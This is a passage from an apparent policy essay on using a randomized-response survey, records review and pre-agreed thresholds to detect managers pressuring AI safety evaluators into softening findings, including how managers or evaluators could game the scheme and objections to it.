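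| Evaluators' complaints above the automatic number | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 0 | Publish the counts and carry out the routine check of records. |
| 1 or 2 | An outside reviewer extends that check to every evaluation in the period. |
| 3 to 5 | A second team also repeats the most important tests, and an outside interviewer speaks to 15 evaluators chosen at random. |
| 6 or more | The board committee also takes over the next release decision until the reviewer has reported. |

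The serious responses start at three because evaluators sometimes answer "yes" by accident. Suppose that each evaluator with nothing to report has a 2% chance of doing so. Even with no pressure, the chance of at least one complaint above the automatic eight is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, but the chance of three or more is under 3%. (The exponent is 32 because a mistake by one of the other eight changes nothing.)

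A threshold of three will also miss some real cases. If four evaluators truthfully answer "yes", the file has about an 83% chance of showing at least three complaints above the automatic number. If only three do, the chance is 50%, because any of them may also be among the eight who get an automatic "yes". A lab that worries more about missing pressure than about wasting effort could start the second row's response at zero and the third row's at two.

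If fewer than 36 of the 40 evaluators reply, the lab should take at least the response in the second row. Otherwise a manager could get a better result by persuading worried evaluators not to answer. The lab could widen the inquiry to other teams if complaints in the comparison group exceed the automatic 60 by 12 or more. An excess of 12 implies that about 5% of the group came under pressure. Accidental answers at the same 2% rate would trigger the wider inquiry less than 1% of the time.

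Suppose everyone replies, and the file shows 12 complaints from evaluators and 63 from the others. The estimate for the evaluators is (12 − 8) / 0.8, or five people out of 40. If nobody made a mistake, the true number is at least four. The estimate for the others is (63 − 60) / 0.8, or about four people out of 300, which accidental answers could easily explain. Any pressure seems to be concentrated on the evaluation team. The lab follows the third row, and the board committee has 30 days to show that the repeated tests and interviews have started, or to publish its reason for refusing.

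### Comparing answers with records

Many of the acts in the main question leave traces. From the first day of testing, the lab should preserve the test plan, every draft of the findings, and the logs that show when each test ran. The evaluators should also send the plan to the outside reviewer before testing starts, so that nobody can rewrite it later.

Testing days are the easiest to check. If the plan allowed 20 working days and the logs show 9, the reviewer asks who approved the cut and why, since automation may have reduced the time needed. The logs also show which required tests were incomplete at sign-off.

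Next the reviewer compares the thresholds in the plan with those in the final report. Illinois and New York will require large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. But a lab may decide that lowering the pass mark for one test is not a material change, so the reviewer can't rely on public notices. Signatories of the EU code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments. The European Commission does not list drafts among the records to keep, so a lab would have to choose to preserve them.

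Comparing drafts takes the most judgement. The reviewer could show two readers both versions of each changed sentence, without revealing which came first, and ask which sounds more alarming. Suppose 10 of the 20 changes that followed comments by fellow evaluators (50%) made the finding milder, compared with 32 of the 40 that followed comments by executives (80%). If executives were only correcting errors, the reviewer would expect the two percentages to be closer. The difference doesn't prove pressure, since executives may read only the most alarming passages, where overstatement is more likely. But the reviewer can use it to decide which changes to ask about, starting with those for which nobody recorded a technical reason.

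The reviewer should compare records with survey results only for the team as a whole. Looking up the drafts of each person with a recorded complaint would undo the garbling, because a softened draft would suggest that the complaint was real.

If evaluators complain of pressure but the drafts show no trace of it, they may have refused the requests, the requests may have come before anyone wrote a draft, or the complaints may be mistaken. Unexplained softening in the drafts without any complaints is more worrying, because evaluators may be afraid to answer or may no longer regard such requests as unusual. A lab should respond to it as it would to three complaints.

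### How managers could game it

| What a manager might do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Tell evaluators what to answer, or discourage them from replying | Answers to the question about interference, or a fall in the response rate |
| Move likely complainers off the team before the survey | A staff list that the holder took from payroll on the first day of testing |
| Write a weak test plan, so that nobody has to cut it later | Fewer tests or days than in the plan for the previous model |
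| Make requests in conversation instead of in writing | Changes in the drafts with no comment or reason attached |
| Ask a friendly team to repeat the tests | The reviewer's records, if the reviewer was supposed to choose the team |
| Revise the thresholds for action after seeing the result | The version that the lab published beforehand |

A manager who hires only agreeable evaluators, and promotes the most agreeable, will rarely need to ask them to soften a finding. The survey might then detect no pressure, and later drafts might be no softer than the first because the first was already mild. Only an independent repeat of the tests would be likely to expose this, so the lab should commission one occasionally even when nobody complains.

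Evaluators could also game the survey. If five who oppose a launch agree to answer "yes", they will add four complaints on average, enough to trigger a repeat of the tests and a round of interviews. The damage is limited because neither step punishes anyone, and the records probably wouldn't support the complaints.

### The case against

Even a well-chosen threshold will eventually produce a false alarm. If the chance is just under 3% per survey and a lab runs two surveys a year, a lab where nobody is ever pressured has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over four years. The second team would then spend days or weeks repeating tests that were sound, while colleagues wondered who had complained. Executives who have been through this once may take the next alarm less seriously.

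Results can also leak. Garbling protects individual evaluators if someone obtains the file, but it doesn't protect the lab from bad publicity. A headline such as "A quarter of safety testers pressured" would spread much faster than an explanation of automatic complaints. A lab that fears this may prefer not to run the survey, and its lawyers may well agree, since a company that has never measured a problem is harder to accuse of ignoring it. Publishing every result on a fixed schedule makes a leak less newsworthy, but the lab has to accept some bad publicity in advance.

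If the survey takes ten minutes, 340 people will spend about 57 hours on it in total. The holder's fee, the comparison of drafts and above all the repeated tests cost far more, and the work takes time from people who could be testing the next model. Spending the money on removing the incentive instead, for example by having the board decide evaluators' pay, might do more good than any survey. But without some measurement, the lab would find it hard to tell whether the change had worked.

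The most serious objection is that a lab may overstate a clean result. Suppose that all 40 evaluators reply and the file contains only the eight automatic complaints. If each pressured evaluator had an even chance of denying it, up to five of the 40 could still have come under pressure. A lab that has just paid for the survey will be tempted to announce that its evaluators face no pressure, and a journalist or regulator may then stop asking. In New York and Illinois, such an announcement might count as a misleading statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. The lab can lower this danger by agreeing beforehand on the sentence it will publish after a clean result, such as "We found no complaints above the automatic number, but up to five of our 40 evaluators could have been pressured if half of those affected denied it."
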